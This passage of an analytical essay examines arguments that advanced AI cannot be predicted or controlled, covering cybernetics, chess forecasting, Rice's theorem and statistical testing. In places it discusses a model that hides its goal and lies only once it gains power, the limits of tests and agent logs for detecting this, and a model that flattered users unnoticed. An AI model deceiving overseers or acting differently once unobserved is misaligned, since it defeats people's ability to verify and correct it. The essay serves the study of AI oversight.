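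Yampolskiy's claim about models has a similar weakness. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a model is a rule that assigns responses to states, so it need not involve understanding how the system thinks. The theorem also applies only to the best possible regulator, whereas an overseer may need only to avoid disaster. It therefore does not show that people must be able to simulate a superintelligence to control it. An overseer must still be able to tell apart the situations that need different responses, but this is a weaker requirement. Yampolskiy also quotes Touchette and Lloyd's result that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without the information.

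### What a set of tests can distinguish

Developers get much of their information about an AI from tests, and a similar counting argument applies to tests. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a broad reading of the law, in which the available information limits how well anyone can select among possibilities. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit. A set of m such tests has at most 2^m patterns of results, so it can sort systems into at most that many kinds. Three tests have eight possible patterns, so if there are nine kinds of system, at least two must produce the same pattern. Telling N kinds apart takes at least log₂ N tests, so a thousand kinds require at least 10 tests and a million require at least 20.

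These are best cases, which require each test to split the remaining possibilities evenly. If ten tests all measure flattery and always agree, they produce only two patterns instead of 1,024. Choosing each test based on earlier results can make better use of the tests, but m answers still cannot distinguish more than 2^m kinds. If a system's answers vary at random, the tester also has to repeat the tests.

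Although 2^m grows quickly with the number of tests, the number of possible systems grows just as quickly with the number of questions they can receive, so even 1,000 tests can leave many systems undistinguished. Suppose that a system can receive 1,100 different questions and gives each one a fixed answer, yes or no. There are 2^1100 such systems. Testing 1,000 of the questions leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, systems that fit every result. For each untested question, half of these systems would answer yes and half no, so the test results alone give no information about the other 100 answers.

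To predict those answers, a tester has to assume something about which systems training is likely to produce. With a strong enough assumption, the tester may need very few tests, and the choice of tests can matter more than their number. For example, if a network trained on red circles and blue squares must have learned to sort by either colour or shape, a single blue circle will show which, whereas more red circles would not.

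A test suite can distinguish between systems only by the behaviour it measures. OpenAI's standard tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, for example, because none of them was designed to measure it. More tests of the same kind might have measured the model's skill at mathematics or coding more precisely without revealing the flattery.

Janssen applies the same principle to the records that AI agents leave. A record can be used to answer a question only if its contents determine the answer. In his example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. An ordinary log shows that each agent took a permitted action. The log could be identical whether or not confidential information reached the traders, so no analysis of the log could determine whether it did. Logging more actions in the same way would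 not help. The log would have to record which information was confidential and where the content of each message came from.

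## Predicting a system more capable than its predictor

Yampolskiy's claim that people cannot model a superintelligence has a simpler basis than cybernetics. A person would apparently have to be as clever as the system to foresee everything it will do. This is true of moves in chess, but some things about a more capable system may still be predictable.

### Moves and results in chess

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A novice who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play just as well by making those moves herself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this, saying that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

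The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that authors who tried to imagine the future in detail increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it.

The result of a chess game is much easier to forecast than the moves. Players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

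E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. A gap of 100 gives 0.64, and 800 gives 0.99. A forecaster can calculate these scores from the ratings alone, without knowing the rules of chess.

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this contrast in *belief in intelligence* (2008). He could not tell the moves of a world champion like Kasparov from those of an ordinary grandmaster, so he would make the same guess about either player's next move. His belief that Kasparov was the better player still implied a testable prediction, that Kasparov would probably win. He could predict this because he knew Kasparov was trying to win. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city may not know which way a friend driving them to the airport will turn at each junction, but can be confident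 that they will get there.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to separate predicting moves from predicting who wins. Before each turn, a forecaster gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The forecaster therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that surprises the forecaster is probably a blunder if RandomBlue played it, but probably better than the forecaster realised if Deep Blue did.

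The chess argument applies only to people relying on their own judgement, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it to find out the next move. It also applies only to predictions that would let the predictor copy the system's skill. Knowing that Deep Blue will never make an illegal move does not make a novice play any better, and knowing that an AI will not lie to its users would not give anyone its ability to design medicines. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that an AI's honesty is unpredictable.

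### When the goal is unknown

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It) applies the chess argument to AI systems that act in the real world. As these systems become more capable, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach the outcome they aim for.

This is useful only if we know what that outcome is. The Elo formula assumes that both players want to win. A grandmaster who has taken a bribe to lose will lose to almost anyone, and greater skill only makes it easier to hide that the loss was deliberate. We can't read a trained model's goal from the rules of a game, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of its behaviour would fit several different goals.

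A forecaster who does not know a system's goal may still be able to predict some of the means it will use. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could infer that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Many different goals require energy, materials or money, so one might expect a capable system to seek them. But it could use the same resources for a harmless goal or a dangerous one.

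Chess is also a closed domain, with a fixed list of legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not knock the board over. An AI agent with internet access has no such list.

### Whether alignment requires prediction

In an essay for a competition about AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more fundamental problem than aligning them. They define safety in terms of a target set of outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives or those in which the AI does not lie. To know that a system is safe, developers must be able to predict whether its behaviour will lead to outcomes in the set. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem.

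An obvious reply is that developers need only know the system's goal, as in chess. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three views of what a goal is and argue that none of them avoids the problem:

| What a goal is | Their objection |
|---|---|
| A summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits like carrots | Developers must already be able to predict the behaviour to know the goal |
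| Something the system learned in training | Developers cannot be sure what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square may have learned to like red floors, and start painting |
| Something engineers wrote into the system | This would solve the problem, but today's leading systems have no such built-in goals |

They are right that developers need some kind of prediction to know in advance that a system is safe. But they accept that developers do not have to predict every output, and the chess argument gives no reason to think coarser predictions are impossible.

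Their main argument for doubting even those predictions has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated.
2. If a procedure could predict whether a system's behaviour would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance.

They conclude that no such procedure can exist. The second premise assumes that the procedure is simpler than the system, because otherwise the system might not be able to run it. The argument might not apply if developers prevented the system from running the procedure, or used a predictor more complex than the system but not intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that either approach would work in practice.

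They defend the first premise as intuitively plausible but do not prove it, and it seems too strong. A chess program that considers only legal moves can be certain, before it has chosen one, that its deliberation will end in a legal move. If a design rules out an outcome, nobody has to follow the deliberation to know that it will not occur.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions, which people regularly make about themselves. Their examples include being fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner. Because the stakes are so high, they still want proof that the error in any such forecast stays within a fixed margin, and they know of no reliable way to provide it. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem as an obstacle to probabilistic prediction, but it supports their argument no better than it supports Yampolskiy's.

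*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* offers a proof by contradiction that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent one. More intelligent agents have better models of their environment, so the less intelligent agent would have to use a worse model to predict a better one. But a model that is worse overall can still be good enough to answer a particular question. A weather program has a far better model of the atmosphere than its operator does, yet the operator can predict that it will publish a forecast at six every morning.

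The essay's argument about goals is more persuasive. If an AI's goal leaves out something people value, a weak system may do little damage, but a more capable one will pursue the goal further and may sacrifice what the goal omits. Developers would therefore have to predict the goals of more capable systems more accurately, even if those goals were no harder to predict.

### Infinitely many interpretations

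The philosopher Marcus Arvan doubts that developers can ever know what a model has learned. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), he compares two rules that a language model might have learned: tell humans the truth, or tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument also works with a later one.

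Arvan argues that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of test results, just as the colour and shape rules both fit the red circles and blue squares. More testing always leaves some situations untested, and nobody can safely test how a model would behave with real power over humanity. He applies the same reasoning to research on models' inner workings, and concludes that developers can never reliably establish that a model is aligned.

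He is right that test results alone cannot rule out every such rule, but the number of rules does not determine how probable they are. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks a model is 99% likely to always be honest. The remaining 1% is divided among infinitely many rules under which the model starts lying in a particular year, with 0.5% for the first year, 0.25% for the second, 0.125% for the third, and so on. If the model is honest throughout the first year, the probability that it will ever lie falls to about 0.5%.

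If the model would start lying only after gaining power, years of honesty without power would leave that 1% unchanged. The forecast would then depend on the forecaster's starting probability, and therefore on what is known about the training. Belrose and Pope made a similar point in objecting to arguments that merely count the ways training could go wrong.

The no-free-lunch theorems make the role of these starting probabilities precise. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), explains that every method of learning from experience performs equally well if all possible problems are equally likely. But some methods can do better if some problems are more likely than others. Arvan's conclusion similarly depends on having a reason to take the misaligned rules seriously, beyond their fit to the data.

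There is little reason to expect a model to learn to start lying on an arbitrary date if nothing in its training rewarded that. A model that waits until it has power is more plausible, because one with hidden aims could gain strategically by waiting. This possibility deserves investigation because of that potential gain, not because infinitely many rules are possible.

Arvan's own remedy also depends on generalising from limited evidence. He suggests controlling AI as societies control people, with policing and incentives that discourage bad behaviour. Expecting this to work means assuming that the system will keep responding to incentives much as it has so far, but the same evidence also fits infinitely many rules under which it would suddenly stop.

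### Rice's theorem

Other arguments for unpredictability come from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The theorem generalises Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. A standard proof has three steps:

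1. Suppose that a program H can always answer this question correctly, for any program and any input.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program like H can exist.

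Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes how Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied this result to AI. A sufficiently powerful AI could run any program, and it could be designed to harm people if that program stops. A procedure that could always determine whether an AI would cause harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

But the result rules out only a procedure that works for every possible AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, by the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators because they need to check only the ones they make.

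For a neural network of fixed size, the question can even be decided in principle. The network performs a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so if its inputs and outputs have a maximum length, someone could run it on every possible input. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that can write to external memory and read it back can carry out much longer computations, though any real computer's memory is still finite. A proof that covers many cases at once could remove the need to check each one.

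Developers can also restrict themselves to designs they can check. A checking program could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and a developer could release only the systems it declares safe. Rice's theorem allows such a checker to be right whenever it gives a definite answer, as long as it answers "don't know" for some systems. For example, if a separate program blocks every payment above $100, and the AI has no other way to pay, engineers can prove without understanding the AI that it will never make a larger payment.

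But "never harms anyone" is much harder to define and enforce than a payment limit. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a system can be flexible enough for general intelligence and still be restricted enough to check. If they are right, the checker might return "don't know" for all the most useful systems. Rice's theorem does not settle whether it would, because that depends on how those systems are designed.

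### Systems with no shortcut

A question about a program may have a computable answer but no quick way to find it. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result substantially faster than by running it, a term associated with the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million is reducible, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 without a million additions. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter version of the earlier essay, Kuhn writes that predicting complex computational systems without running them is often impossible.

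A developer could still run a copy of an irreducible system in a simulation before release. The system might behave differently in the real environment, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did, but this can happen with even a simple program if the simulation misrepresents its environment.

Some features of an irreducible process may be easy to predict. Suppose a program shuffles a pack of cards a million times by a complicated rule, and the only way to find the final order is to carry out every shuffle. Anyone can still predict that the pack will contain 52 cards. Similarly, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, although it could not have predicted each of GPT-4's answers this way. Anyone who argues that an AI's safety is unpredictable because the system is irreducible would have to show that safety is more like the order of the cards than their number.

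### Guarantees and useful forecasts

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results relevant to AI into five kinds:

| Kind of limit | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proving every truth about programs or formal systems | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Telling apart causes that produce the same evidence | Armstrong and Mindermann's result on preferences |
| Induction | Drawing certain conclusions from limited experience | The no-free-lunch theorems |
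| Trade-offs | Meeting several conflicting demands at once | Arrow's theorem on voting systems |
| Intractability | Completing a calculation with limited time and memory | Limits on efficient learning |

They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety. They also note that AI systems operate in a physical world whose basic rules nobody fully knows, so even a perfect proof about the program would leave some uncertainty about its effects. But they think probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and leave open how much certainty is enough.

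This conclusion is notable because Yampolskiy is also a leading advocate of the view that advanced AI is unpredictable and uncontrollable. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that his proof of unpredictability rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, not imperfect predictions that are accurate enough to be useful. His proof of uncontrollability relies on paradoxical orders such as "Disobey this order", which Haider also discusses. Neither an AI nor a person can obey that order without disobeying it, so, as Brcic and Yampolskiy observe, the proof would equally rule out perfect control over other people or oneself.

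A forecast can fall well short of a guarantee and still be useful, and no theorem about all possible programs rules out estimating a model's failure rate from a random sample. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful replies. If the rate of harmful conversations were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided future conversations resemble the tested ones and the model behaves the same way in them.

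That may be good enough for a model that occasionally gives bad cooking advice, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. Even then, the tests would not show whether the model would behave differently once it had real power.
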